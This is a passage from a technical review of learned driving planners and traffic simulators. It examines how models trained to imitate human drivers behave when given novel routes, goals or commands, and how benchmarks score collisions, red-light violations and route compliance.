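where L_D trains the discriminator, L_BC is the cloning loss, and the weights λ set the balance. The adversarial loss for the driving model is L_P = −E[log D(s)], averaged over the states s that the model reaches. D(s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that s comes from a human recording. A state that could be either, with D at 0.5, adds 0.69 to the average, and an obviously artificial one, with D at 0.01, adds 4.6. In the main experiments each adversarial loss had twice the weight of the cloning loss.

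Because the next state is the current state plus the model's output, training can calculate how slightly more steering now would have changed the discriminator's score some seconds later. It can therefore penalise an early action for its later effects. In theory, the worst-case error then grows in proportion to the length of the drive, instead of with its square as in behaviour cloning.

This training addresses covariate shift, but it does much less for missing pairs of scene and route, because the model had the logged route on every practice drive. If the human went straight on, the model never practised a left turn in that scene, and the discriminator never evaluated one. Any benefit on novel routes therefore has to come from the model driving better in general. Robust Type Conditioning differs because it also trains on randomly drawn types.

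### Logged routes and novel routes

Bronstein and colleagues failed a whole segment if, at any moment, the vehicle left the route, touched another object, or left the drivable surface. The route criterion was lenient because it accepted any valid lane along the correct streets.

With the logged route, the best model succeeded in 98.22% of 82,198 randomly sampled segments. Replaying the human driver succeeded in 98.62%, and most of the failures were cases where the driver left the route they were supposed to follow. The same kind of model without a route input succeeded in 89.84%.

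Those figures make the model look better than it is. Suppose the recorded driver turned left and an oncoming car slowed to let them through. In the replay, the oncoming car slows again, whatever the tested model does. A model that associates slowing oncoming traffic with left turns will turn left even if it ignores its route, and the test will count that as following the route. The replay also leaves a gap in the traffic where a left-turning car needs one.

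For a harder test, the researchers selected the 18,593 segments in which the search had found several distinct routes, for example one going straight through a junction and one turning right. They ran each model from the same starting states with the logged route and with a novel one. Other road users repeated their recorded movements in both cases. Each cell below gives the logged-route result and then the novel-route result.

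| | Success | Left the route | Collision | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with route | 92.22% → 80.34% | 1.90% → 7.82% | 4.94% → 11.09% | 1.30% → 4.87% |
| Adversarial, with route | 95.91% → 88.11% | 1.86% → 5.80% | 1.31% → 4.78% | 1.22% → 3.16% |
| Both losses, with route | 97.05% → 89.65% | 1.90% → 5.67% | 0.67% → 4.41% | 0.48% → 1.60% |
| Both losses, no route | 71.97% → 20.27% | 26.96% → 78.52% | 1.72% → 1.69% | 1.37% → 1.32% |

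The model in the bottom row has no route input, so its driving hardly changed when the researchers swapped the route. Both figures in each cell describe the same behaviour scored against two different routes, which is why the collision rate barely changes. The gap in route-following is more informative, since the model stayed on the logged route in 73% of segments and on the novel one in 21%, although it was given neither as input.

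Bronstein and colleagues take this as a sign that correlated inputs, such as the movements of other vehicles, lead the model to follow the recorded path. That is probably part of the explanation, but the logged route was also the one the search ranked fastest, and the car began each segment in the lane and at the speed of a driver intending to take it. A model that only predicted the most likely continuation would also tend to follow that route, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

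The best version of the model with a route input stayed on 94% of the novel routes, but the number of segments with collisions rose from about 125 to about 820. A model with no route input, which made no attempt to follow the new route, collided less than half as often. This looks more like a failure caused by following the route into dangerous situations than by ignoring it, though the rate of leaving the route also tripled.

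On novel routes, success fell by 7.4 percentage points for the model trained with both adversarial and cloning losses, and by 11.9 for the model trained with cloning alone. The combined model's collision rate rose by a larger factor, though, because it had so few collisions to begin with. Its rate rose more than sixfold, while the cloned model's a little more than doubled. The best mixture of losses gave the adversarial loss a larger share on novel routes than on logged ones. Adding cloning to the adversarial loss made no clear difference to collisions or route-following on novel routes, but it halved the number of segments in which the car left the road.

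The researchers also sorted segments by difficulty, using a classifier trained on cases that human labellers had marked as realistic collisions or close calls. Every model did worse on harder segments, and worse again on novel routes. The hardest novel-route group had only 302 segments, so its exact figures are less reliable.

### When the other cars react

The simulator may have caused some of the 820 collisions, because replayed traffic cannot yield to a car that has left the recorded path.

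Bronstein and colleagues tested this by having a reactive model, similar in design to the Symphony simulator, control eight road users in each segment. They used only the 4,406 segments in which the car's sensors had fully observed at least eight road users, many of them on congested streets. All the results below are for novel routes, first with replayed traffic and then with reactive agents.

| | Success | Left the route | Collision |
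|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with route | 59.07% → 72.38% | 8.66% → 9.02% | 32.29% → 17.22% |
| Adversarial, with route | 77.77% → 83.38% | 7.24% → 6.77% | 15.70% → 9.48% |
| Both losses, with route | 78.05% → 85.69% | 8.95% → 7.04% | 14.09% → 7.27% |

The objection has considerable merit, since between 40% and 48% of the collisions disappeared once nearby traffic could respond. The best model also left its route less often, and the researchers infer that some novel routes had been impossible to follow unless someone gave way. That inference rests mainly on the best model's result, because the change in route failures for the other two models is within the margin of error.

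The reactive agents may not have fully solved the problem. The researchers chose the eight road users closest to the recorded path, not to the novel one, so a car on the side street the model was turning into could still have been replaying its recorded motion.

Reactive traffic can have the opposite problem of making collisions too easy to avoid. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) used *Waymax*, Waymo's public driving simulator, to train a planner by reinforcement learning among simulated cars that followed their recorded paths but braked for anything in front of them. The planner collided in 6.50% of segments among these cars and in 25.15% among cars that replayed their recorded motion exactly. The cars in training had always stopped for it, so it learned little about avoiding them. Bronstein and colleagues did not train their planner alongside reactive agents, so it could not have learned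 to rely on their braking. When it made a mistake, however, another car could still have prevented a collision by braking in time.

Neither the replay nor the reactive-agent simulation gives the true collision rate. Replay counts collisions that real drivers would have avoided, and reactive agents may avoid collisions that the model would otherwise have caused. The paper acknowledges that fault is hard to assign when a reactive agent and the tested car collide.

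Bronstein and colleagues conclude that even with reactive agents, the planner does worse on novel routes than on logged ones. This is very likely right, since 85.69% is far below 97.05%. However, the two figures come from different sets of segments, and the congested set is harder. The team published no logged-route result for the 4,406 segments, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

### Red lights in an experiment that did not count them

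The model received the state of the traffic lights as an input, but none of the three failure measures checked whether it obeyed them. If the car crossed the stop line on red, turned into an empty street and stayed on its route, the segment counted as a success. The researchers also reported how far the model got along the route compared with the human driver, and running the light would have improved that score.

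Some red-light violations would show up as collisions, because cross traffic with a green light would hit the car. The published rates don't show how many of the 4.41% were collisions caused by running a red light, or how many violations caused no collision. The experiment is good evidence that an unfamiliar pairing of scene and route makes a learned planner less safe, but it doesn't show how often such a planner runs red lights.

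Red-light violations on novel routes are hard to count properly because a simulated car that leaves the recorded route can reach junctions whose lights nobody recorded. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons why replayed scenes fail, along with the lack of traffic on streets the car's sensors did not cover. Its simulator generates the missing lights and traffic as the drive goes on. The paper measures traffic-light violations for all simulated vehicles together and compares the proportion with that in real recordings, so a simulator scores well if its drivers run lights as often as real people do. This is a sensible way to judge simulated traffic, but it does not measure how safe a planner is.

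### What the researchers concluded

The abstract of the 2022 paper describes a policy that can "navigate robustly even in a zero-shot setting", meaning on routes with no demonstration in the scene at hand. Bronstein and colleagues are more cautious when discussing the results, writing that "purely associative feature conditioning may be insufficient" for following routes as well as the expert. Supplying the route as another input and letting the network learn how to use it may not be enough.

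Giving the model a route raised its completion of novel routes from a fifth to nine tenths. But it still failed in 10.35% of ten-second segments, or once every 97 seconds of driving. The test was admittedly hard, since it used places selected for having several routes and traffic that would not yield. Even so, the model could not be used on a road without further safeguards, and the researchers say any imitation model used for planning needs them to enforce hard constraints such as avoiding collisions.

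As next steps, the researchers suggested adding constraints or penalties to training and refining the model with reinforcement learning. The training losses had not included the failure measures, so they did not penalize collisions more than other departures from human driving, except to the extent that the discriminator scored collisions as unusual.

There is less evidence for the stronger claim that conditioning on a route is inadequate in principle. The researchers varied the losses and whether the model received the route, but they did not train on novel routes, vary the amount of data or try another way of feeding the route into the network. A better-trained model of the same design might have closed much of the gap.

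### Waymo's models since then

The 2022 figures are out of date. Waymo has since changed the size of its models, how it trains them and the systems around them. Its later publications describe some of these changes but give less information about novel routes.

In 2023 Fu and colleagues used their simulator to compare cloned planners with and without a route. Planners given the route strayed from it in 0.96% of segments, compared with 2.31% for those without it, and collided in 4.59%, compared with 4.92%. The route always began with the road the recorded car had taken, although the simulator also marks every other feasible path in a scene as "off-route" and so could have supported a test on novel routes.

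Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent account in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They first trained models to predict the movements of eight road users at once, on 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers, roughly fifty times the distance in the 2022 study. They then added the route, as a line on the map, in a short extra round of training. Even for the smallest model, this round took about a thousandth of the computation of the first, so each model learned most of its driving behavior before it received a route.

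The 2022 model acted on its sample, but the resulting planner samples 128 possible plans at each step and picks the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustable bonus for progress along the route. If 120 of the plans wait at a red light and eight drive on, the planner waits unless the bonus is large. This method doesn't help if an unfamiliar route makes most of the 128 plans drive through the light.

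Baniodeh and colleagues tested their planners in 30-second runs among a mixture of replayed and reactive road users, and failures fell steadily as the computation used in the first round of training increased. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or got much further, or much less far, than the human driver had. This test can catch a car that runs a light where the human waited, but it records that as excessive progress, the same category as a car that only drove faster. Because it measures progress against the human driver's, the test is hard to apply to a route the human did not drive. Larger models got better at driving like the person in the recording, but these results don't show whether the penalty for a novel route shrank along with their other failures.

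Waymo's work on camera-based planners uses cruder commands. *S4-Driver*, a driving model built on a multimodal language model, has no "stop" command. A footnote in *S4-Driver* (2025) explains that a navigation system cannot supply such a command and that it might leak future information, such as the state of traffic lights. Igl and colleagues had described this danger two years earlier, and leaving the command out is an easy precaution.

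The public dataset from Xu and colleagues still ties each command to the path the car actually drove. For selected moments, human experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A planner can therefore score well even if it reacts to a hazard differently from the recorded driver, but the scoring doesn't allow for a different destination.

Waymo now has a simulator that could run the missing test with full camera and lidar images. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that can simulate a recorded drive along "a completely new route". Methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down visually when the car strays too far from the recorded path, because they have no images of the areas it enters. The generative model creates the missing images, and engineers can set the traffic lights. Waymo has shown examples of such drives but no success rates.

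The company is less specific about the software in its cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data with a vision-language model for unusual situations, and produces candidate paths for the car. Smaller copies run on board. Training includes reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. The description omits how the route enters the model.

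By August 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) again argues against replayed traffic, which it calls "completely indifferent to your actions". (Waymo calls such replays "open-loop simulation", even though the tested car moves freely in them.) It also says that the checking layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In principle, this provides the safeguard that the 2022 prototype lacked, because a path over the stop line at a red light would break a traffic law whatever the route. Waymo does not report how often the layer intervenes or misses a violation.

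Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, went further in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into steering, and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Axios notes that this standard also favours Waymo over newer rivals. Thirumalai's statement is consistent with what Bronstein and colleagues found four years earlier with a much smaller model, but without published measurements, outsiders cannot tell whether unfamiliar routes contributed to the systems' failure to meet the standard.

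## Simulated road users given goals they would not have chosen

Test engineers also deliberately give unfamiliar goals to the simulated traffic around the car under test. A self-driving car has to cope with drivers who cut in late or fail to yield, but such events are rare in recordings. An engineer can therefore take an ordinary recorded scene and set one simulated vehicle to reach a certain point, hold a certain speed or cut in ahead of another car.

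An order is useful only if the vehicle would probably have done something else without it, so the pairing of scene and intention is out of distribution by design. The engineer wants the vehicle to carry out the order and otherwise drive as a person would, including waiting at red lights.

### Waypoints and target speeds

*Control-ITRA* (Lioutas, Ścibior and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of command to an existing traffic model. The model takes a top-down image of the vehicle's surroundings and outputs acceleration and steering. One kind of command is a waypoint, which is a coloured circle drawn in that image. When the vehicle comes within 2 m of the circle's centre, the next circle appears. The vehicle has no deadline for reaching a waypoint, and the researchers intend it to ignore any that it can't reach safely.

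A target speed has no natural place in an image, so it enters through the network's layers with a technique called FiLM. For each layer, a small function turns the target speed into a scale γ and a shift β, and the layer's input x becomes γx + β. When γ = 1 and β = 0, the input is unchanged, so the same model can drive with or without a target speed.

The training data were over 1,000 hours of drone footage of traffic in 19 countries, cut into four-second segments. The goals were taken from what each vehicle did later in the recording, so every waypoint was a place it reached and every target speed was one it drove at.

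The obvious waypoint to train on is the vehicle's position at the end of the segment. A model trained this way reached 99% of its waypoints in four-second tests and collided in 0.1% of them. In eight-second tests, with the position after eight seconds as the waypoint, it still reached 96% but collided in 29% of the tests, because it rushed to arrive after four seconds. A second model, trained on waypoints at random distances along the recorded path, reached only 77% but collided in 3%, about as often as it did without a waypoint (4%). This is a clear example of conditional type shift. The waypoint didn't specify an arrival time, but in the first model's training the vehicle always arrived after four seconds.

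### Red lights in unseen locations

Lioutas and colleagues then tested the second model in TorchDriveEnv, a simulated driving environment with five test locations taken from CARLA. A run ended at the first collision, departure from the road or red-light violation.

Waypoints did not make the model run more red lights. With no other traffic, it ran a red light in 17% of runs with waypoints and 21% without. In traffic, the figures were 9% and 10%. The model also reached more than twice as many waypoints when it could see them. With waypoints, the share of runs that ended off the road rose from 8% to 20% when there was no other traffic, but fell from 11% to 2% in traffic, where collisions also fell from 21% to 11%.

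These waypoints presumably marked out sensible routes, so the experiment tested new places more than unusual instructions. Each run also ended at the first failure, so any failures that would have come later were not recorded. One comparison method, trained by reinforcement learning, ran a red light in only 2% of runs, almost certainly because it had left the road in 99% of them.

Target speeds had a much larger effect. The researchers tried seven speeds, with 600 runs for each speed and traffic setting. Each cell below gives the result without the order, then with it.

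| Target speed | Target reached, no traffic | Red-light violations, no traffic | Red-light violations, in traffic | Collisions, in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 29.8% → 84.3% | 21% → 11% | 10% → 6% | 21% → 18% |
| 20 km/h | 71.5% → 79.8% | 21% → 17% | 10% → 12% | 23% → 23% |
| 35 km/h | 36.8% → 65.5% | 21% → 31% | 11% → 19% | 21% → 35% |
| 55 km/h | 6.0% → 32.0% | 22% → 45% | 13% → 23% | 22% → 40% |
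| 70 km/h | 1.0% → 5.0% | 22% → 41% | 11% → 23% | 21% → 37% |
| 90 km/h | 0.0% → 0.6% | 23% → 37% | 10% → 19% | 22% → 40% |
| 110 km/h | 0.0% → 0.3% | 19% → 35% | 9% → 17% | 22% → 41% |

When told to hold 55 km/h, the model ran about twice as many red lights as before, although a careful driver given the same instruction would still stop at them. The paper concludes that the model can meet its conditions "without increasing infraction rates", which fits the results for waypoints in traffic but not those for target speeds of 35 km/h or more.

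There are at least three possible reasons. First, a faster car meets more junctions in a 20-second run. Second, it needs more room to stop. Third, the timing leak may play a part again, because in training a car that stood at a stop line with a target of 55 km/h soon accelerated to that speed, usually because the light had changed. The experiment does not separate these explanations, though counting violations per red light encountered would remove the effect of meeting more junctions. Lioutas and colleagues regard target speed as an indirect way to control aggressiveness, and say they expected the extra collisions.

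The bottom row is the oddest. The order to reach 110 km/h nearly doubled the model's red-light violations, even though the model almost never reached that speed. It rarely did so partly because the test roads were unsuitable for 110 km/h and the training data contained few such speeds.

### How Waymo's benchmark scores a red light

Lioutas and colleagues counted violations directly. Many other researchers evaluate their simulators on a public benchmark, which Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes. An entrant receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score measures how likely the recorded future is, given those 32 versions. It combines measures of motion, interaction between road users and how vehicles keep to the map.

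Since 2025, those measures have included traffic-light violations, for vehicles only. If the recorded driver waited at a red light and the simulated vehicle runs it in eight of the 32 versions, the other 24 match the recording, so the vehicle scores roughly 24/32, or 0.75. If the recorded driver had run the light, the same 32 versions would score about 0.25, and a simulator whose vehicle always stopped would score close to zero. Like Robust Type Conditioning, the measure rewards resemblance to recorded drivers rather than obedience to the law.

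*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the weights in the total score. Traffic lights count for 0.05, while collisions and leaving the road count for 0.25 each. If every vehicle scored 0.75 on lights, the total would drop by about 0.0125, which is noticeable because the eight simulators the paper compares differ by only 0.0044 overall. In practice, the traffic-light measure hardly separates the simulators. Three versions of the simulator SMART scored between 0.9805 and 0.9817 on it. These scores can't be read as violation rates, but *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) also reports red-light violations as a plain rate, which is easier to interpret.

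So the benchmark does now score red lights, but only for vehicles that nobody has given an order. If an engineer tells a simulated car to turn left where the recorded driver went straight, the car loses points by obeying. (Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but according to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the leaderboards are still open.)

### Goals relabelled from what the vehicle reached

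*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark's score to train a simulator. It starts from SMART, which builds each vehicle's path from half-second movements much as a language model builds a sentence from words. It generates several versions of a scene, scores the group with each version left out in turn, and rewards a version if the score falls without it.

For vehicles that take orders, the reward has two parts:

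R = 0.9 × realism + 0.1 × goals reached

A vehicle rarely arrives at a given point by chance, so at first it would hardly ever earn the second part. The researchers therefore took the most realistic of several simulated drives and used the places where its vehicles had ended up as additional goals. This relabelling, known as hindsight experience replay, guarantees that the model can reach the added goals, but it also puts them where the model already tends to go. If SMART always stops at a particular red light, relabelling adds a goal at the stop line and none beyond it.

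When the goals were the vehicles' recorded end positions, the realism score fell only slightly, from 0.7830 without goals to between 0.7774 and 0.7827 with them, depending on how the goal entered the network and what counted as reaching it. The share of goals missed fell from 16.6% to between 9.2% and 15.0%.

To test unusual goals, the researchers picked 100 scenes in which the main vehicle had several valid manoeuvres. For each scene, they chose by hand a goal that the recorded driver had not pursued, such as a U-turn or a turn into another street. The trained versions passed within 2 m of the goal in 51% to 75% of cases. The original SMART, which had not been trained to follow goals, came that close in 43%, which suggests that many of the goals were probably ones it might have reached anyway. The paper reports goal completion for this test but not realism, collisions or red-light violations.

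In another test, the researchers moved the goal to where the vehicle would be up to three seconds after the recording ended if it kept its speed. For a car still moving at 5 m/s as it brakes for a red light, this can put the goal 15 m further on, quite possibly in the junction. Again, the paper reports only how often the vehicles reached the goal.

One published example does involve a red light. The original SMART always stopped at the light, while the trained version either stopped or turned right, depending on its goal. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right on red after a full stop unless a sign forbids it. It is unclear from the description whether the car stopped first, so the turn could be either lawful or a violation.

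### Borrowing intentions from similar scenes

Ahmadi and colleagues chose their alternative goals by hand, whereas *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice. It searches the recordings for a vehicle in similar surroundings that did something else, such as turning, stopping or changing lanes, and transfers that vehicle's intention to the vehicle in the current scene. The intention can be a sketched path, a text instruction or a code that a separate network computes from the recorded behaviour. It enters the traffic model through FiLM layers, as target speeds do in Control-ITRA, and the original model stays unchanged.

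The researchers selected 250 vehicles and gave each up to four different intentions.

| Order | Manoeuvre completed | Collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.63% | 2.52% |
| Sketched path | 70.61% | 8.36% | 2.52% |
| Behaviour code | 73.89% | 7.74% | 2.51% |
| Text | 69.84% | 5.20% | 2.27% |

Sketched paths raised collisions by about half, and behaviour codes raised them by more than a third. Text instructions did not raise collisions, perhaps because they constrain vehicles less. Vehicles given text strayed 2.4 m on average from the path they were meant to imitate, compared with 0.4 m for those given sketches.

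Chen and colleagues used a planner score here instead of the Waymo benchmark score, because the vehicles were supposed to depart from the recording. The planner score combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures, and it rose slightly, from 78.4 without orders to between 79.3 and 80.3 with them. These scores are not quite comparable, because progress is measured along the ordered path for vehicles that have one and along the road for those that don't.

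Rare behaviours were harder. The researchers took eight kinds from the 0.1% of scenes that were hardest to predict, including tight merges, aggressive U-turns and weaving across several lanes. When they transferred these behaviours to vehicles in matching surroundings, 15.7% of runs ended in a collision and 6.6% ended off the road. When they chose the vehicles at random, the figures were 31.8% and 15.5%. The kinds of behaviour were the same both times, so this is good evidence that the danger depends on the combination of the ordered behaviour and the scene. Even with matching, the collision rate is high for a simulator meant to produce believable driving.

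In some of the failures, simulated vehicles followed their instructions despite the surrounding traffic. One stopped as instructed although another vehicle was close behind it, and one forced its way through dense traffic to complete its manoeuvre.

ECoSim has an explicit setting for this trade-off. At each step, the unconditioned model and the conditioned one each give every possible movement a score, called a logit, and the system mixes the two:

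L = L_base + ω(L_control − L_base)

With ω at 0 the order has no effect, and with ω at 1 only the conditioned model counts. The researchers used 0.5 for sketches, 0.7 for behaviour codes and 1 for text. Suppose that at a red light the base model would wait with 98% probability and the conditioned model with 10%. At ω = 0.5 the mixture waits with 70% probability, but the model chooses again every half second. If the probabilities stay the same, the chance that the car is still waiting after two seconds (four choices) is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

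The experiments could not have detected such a violation. The planner score normally includes a factor for obeying traffic lights, but Chen and colleagues set that factor to 1 for every run because their evaluation did not cover signal states. A vehicle that ran a red light lost no points unless it also hit something or left the road.

### When other vehicles react to a private instruction

An instruction given to one simulated vehicle can also make other vehicles behave wrongly. Tung and colleagues describe a case in which vehicle A is instructed to cut in late ahead of vehicle B. B has no instruction and should keep its speed until A moves over, but in some simulators it slows down while A is still driving straight. The researchers call the cause intent leakage.

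The instruction can reach B in two ways. Some simulators give every vehicle the text for the whole scene. Others give each vehicle only its own text but let its part of the network read the other vehicles' planned movements, including A's planned cut-in.

An early reaction is hard to identify in a single run, because drivers sometimes brake for no obvious reason. Tung and colleagues therefore run each scene twice:

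1. They run it with the instructions and save the movements of the instructed vehicles.
2. They run it again with the same random numbers but without the instructions, and make those vehicles repeat their saved movements.

The surrounding vehicles meet the same visible traffic in both runs. If no instruction leaks, they get identical inputs at every step and must move identically. In symbols, a simulator is free of leaks if

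p(xᵢ | c, ξ, C) = p(xᵢ | c, ξ, Cᵢ)

where xᵢ is the next movement of vehicle i, c is everything that has visibly happened so far, ξ is the random numbers, C is all the instructions and Cᵢ is the vehicle's own. Any difference between the two runs is a leak, and ordinary reactions to visible movement cancel out.

The researchers applied this test to 1,000 scenes. They counted a nearby moving vehicle that had no instruction as affected if its positions in the two runs differed by more than half a metre.

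| Design | After 1 s | After 4 s | After 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle receives all the text | 22.2% | 69.2% | 82.7% |
| Vehicles read each other's plans | 0.1% | 11.2% | 26.7% |
| ECoSim | 0.1% | 7.1% | 22.6% |
| CaFe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top two rows are published designs rebuilt on a common base model, while ECoSim is the published system itself. In the three designs that leak, the affected vehicles were on average 2.8 to 4.1 m out of place after eight seconds.

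These percentages do not measure how many vehicles braked too early, because a tiny difference in the first second can grow to half a metre by the eighth, and one displaced vehicle can displace the next. In a separate test, Tung and colleagues let all the vehicles drive freely and recorded which of the pair first departed from its uninstructed path. In the design where vehicles read each other's plans, B did so before A in 2.6% of runs. Although leaks were common in that design, a reaction that came before its cause was fairly rare. They do not give this figure for the design that sends all the text to everyone, where it may well be higher.

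### Two streams, one of them without instructions

CaFe, their remedy, runs the traffic model twice every simulated second. The private stream plans each vehicle's movement from the scene and its own instruction. The public stream predicts what every vehicle will do from its visible movement alone, without the instructions. To account for A, B's plan uses the public prediction for A, never A's private plan. B can still anticipate a cut-in if A slows down or drifts towards the line, as a human driver would.

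A simpler remedy is to let each vehicle use only the others' past movements. This also removes the leak, but B then hit A in 9.8% of runs, compared with 5.8% with CaFe. On Waymo's benchmark, CaFe scored almost the same (0.7631) as the design that lets vehicles read each other's plans (0.7628).

The instructions had surprisingly little effect. CaFe's vehicles carried out 40.8% of the instructed actions at the right time, compared with 38.0% for the base model, which received no instructions. Tung and colleagues derived the instructions from what the recorded drivers did, so a good traffic model will often do the same unprompted. For the same reason, the experiment did not test instructions that the recorded driver would have been unlikely to follow. The researchers tested only language instructions, although they expect the same separation to work for goal points.

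To find out why a vehicle in their dataset had slowed or stopped, they simulated a "ghost" of it that carried on, and checked what the ghost would have met first. If the ghost reached a red stop line before it met another road user, they attributed the reaction to the signal. A vehicle could learn from "pull away after four seconds" that its light is about to turn green, so an instruction that describes such a reaction never gives its timing, and no instruction mentions a signal. Tung and colleagues use the benchmark's 2025 measures, so red lights count towards CaFe's realism score, but they publish no separate violation rate.

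### Tests that become too easy or too hard

A leak makes some of the reactive agents respond too soon. Suppose the tested car is following B, and A's cut-in forces B to slow from 15 to 11 m/s. If B reacts when A moves over, it might have one second to slow down and would brake at 4 m/s². With two seconds of leaked warning, B has three seconds and only needs to brake at 1.3 m/s². The tested car then never faces the hard braking the engineer meant to test, and a planner that would have hit B can pass the test.

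Waymo's benchmark rules prevent part of this problem. Entrants have to model the tested car separately from the other road users, so neither can use the other's unexecuted plans. The rules do not require the same separation between A and B.

Errors by the simulated vehicle that was given the goal usually make the tested car look worse than it is. If a simulated car runs a red light because it has a target speed of 55 km/h, it may hit a tested car that has a green light. Real drivers also run red lights, so an engineer may want this test. But if the engineer only wanted faster traffic, the results will include collisions that the tested car may have had no fair chance of avoiding. A planner trained in such traffic might learn to hesitate at green lights.

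A high realism score does not rule out either error, because the benchmark contains no orders and compares each simulated vehicle with what a recorded driver did. Engineers can check for both errors directly by counting red-light violations separately for vehicles with and without orders, as Lioutas and colleagues did, and by running the paired replay test on any simulator that lets them fix the random numbers and replay a vehicle's movements.

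## Camera-based planners given a different command at the same junction

A simulated vehicle told to hold 55 km/h often ran red lights to do so. Planners that drive from camera images tend instead to ignore the command at junctions. Many go straight when told to turn left where the recorded driver went straight. Wu and colleagues, at BMW and in Karlsruhe, measured how often this happens in a December 2025 paper, which they revised in October 2026.

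Wu and colleagues' main example is Hydra-MDP, which won the first public contest on the driving benchmark NAVSIM in 2024. It is a trajectory-scoring planner, meaning it chooses from a fixed list of paths instead of generating a new one. They gave it 4,096 four-second paths, obtained by grouping the paths of human drivers. The network predicts several scores for each path, such as its chance of avoiding a collision, and the planner takes the path with the best weighted total. If it does not follow the command "turn left", the list probably included a left turn but another path scored higher.

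Wu and colleagues gave Hydra-MDP every feasible command at 1,512 test junctions, 3,531 commands in all, and it followed 69.6% of them, or about 2,458. Their abstract says that planners of this kind ignore over 30% of alternative commands, but the true share is probably higher, about half for Hydra-MDP, because the 69.6% also covers the commands that the recorded drivers followed. There should be 1,512 of these original commands, which leaves 2,019 alternatives. A planner that always copied the recorded manoeuvre would comply with 43% of all commands without using the command at all. If Hydra-MDP followed every original command, it followed only 946 of the alternatives, or 47%. If it missed a tenth of the originals, it followed 54% of the alternatives.

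Waymo's 2022 prototype, which received a detailed route line, stayed on 94% of its novel routes. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a one-word command gives a network less information than a route line does.

### Credit for the wrong street

Wu and colleagues name two causes, one in the scoring and one in the data. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the usual scoring. The planner sees one moment of a real recording and commits to a four-second plan. A simple simulator then carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score:

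PDM = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. A failure in either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC checks the time to a possible collision, and C measures comfort. EP, or ego progress, is the distance covered along the route divided by the distance a rule-based reference planner could safely cover.

None of these terms directly measures whether the car took the right street. A car that goes straight when it should turn left loses part of its progress score but no points on the other terms. It keeps the rest of its progress score because both routes share the approach to the junction, which may take up much of the four seconds.

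Wu and colleagues therefore add a binary measure, Navigation Compliance or NAVI, which is 1 if the plan follows the route that belongs to the command and 0 if it does not. Their Controllability Measure, CM, rewards plans that are both compliant and safe. Its published values closely match the average product of the two scores over all N pairs of scene and command:

CM ≈ (1/N) Σ NAVIᵢ × PDMᵢ

For Hydra-MDP, multiplying the two averages gives 0.696 × 91.4 = 63.6, and the reported CM is 63.8.

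An invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. At one junction the recorded driver went straight on, but left and right turns are also possible. Planner A always goes straight on. Its progress is 0.9 when the command is to go straight and 0.6 when the command is to turn. Planner B obeys every command but drives more slowly, so its progress is always 0.7. Both are otherwise faultless.

| | PDM, "straight" | PDM, "left" | PDM, "right" | Average PDM | CM |
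|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 95.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 31.9 |
| Planner B | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

The ordinary benchmark uses only the recorded command, so A scores eight points higher than B. Even in a test with all three commands, A and B score the same if the test averages the PDM score.

The second cause is that each recorded scene comes with only one command. If the network can predict the driver's next action from the scene alone, training does not penalise it for ignoring the command.

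Wu and colleagues' own planner, NaviHydra, gives a good illustration of how well this fault can hide. They trained it with and without a loss for predicting NAVI. On ordinary NAVSIM scenes the two versions complied with 98.0% and 97.8% of commands. With every feasible command at the test junctions, the figures were 87.6% and 64.8%. (The planners in the ordinary test also had lidar, but that hardly explains a gap of this size.)

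### Training on commands nobody followed

To fill the gap in the data, Wu and colleagues built NavControl from junction scenes in NAVSIM. They listed every feasible command for each scene and annotated the route for each command. The dataset has 14,918 scenes and 34,268 direction samples, or about 2.3 per scene. Of these scenes, 13,406 are for training and validation. "Feasible" presumably refers to the road layout, since a turn that the map allows can still be unsafe at that moment.

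No human had driven the alternative routes, so there was no recorded path to imitate. Wu and colleagues used the candidate with the highest CM, out of 4,096, as the expert's path.

NaviHydra differs from Hydra-MDP mainly in predicting NAVI for each candidate path and in gathering information from the places on its internal top-down map that the path passes through. To choose a path, it adds up the weighted logarithms of each candidate's predicted scores. NAVI has a weight of 0.25 and time to collision a weight of 0.99, so a safety concern can outweigh the command. Suppose one path goes the wrong way, with a predicted NAVI of 10%, and another follows the route but has only a 50% chance of keeping a safe time gap. NAVI contributes 0.25 × ln 0.1, or −0.58, to the first path's total, and time to collision contributes 0.99 × ln 0.5, or −0.69, to the second's. If the paths are otherwise equal,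 the planner chooses the wrong way because its total is higher.

The table gives each planner's results on the NavControl test scenes before and after training on the added data.

| | NAVI | PDM score | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
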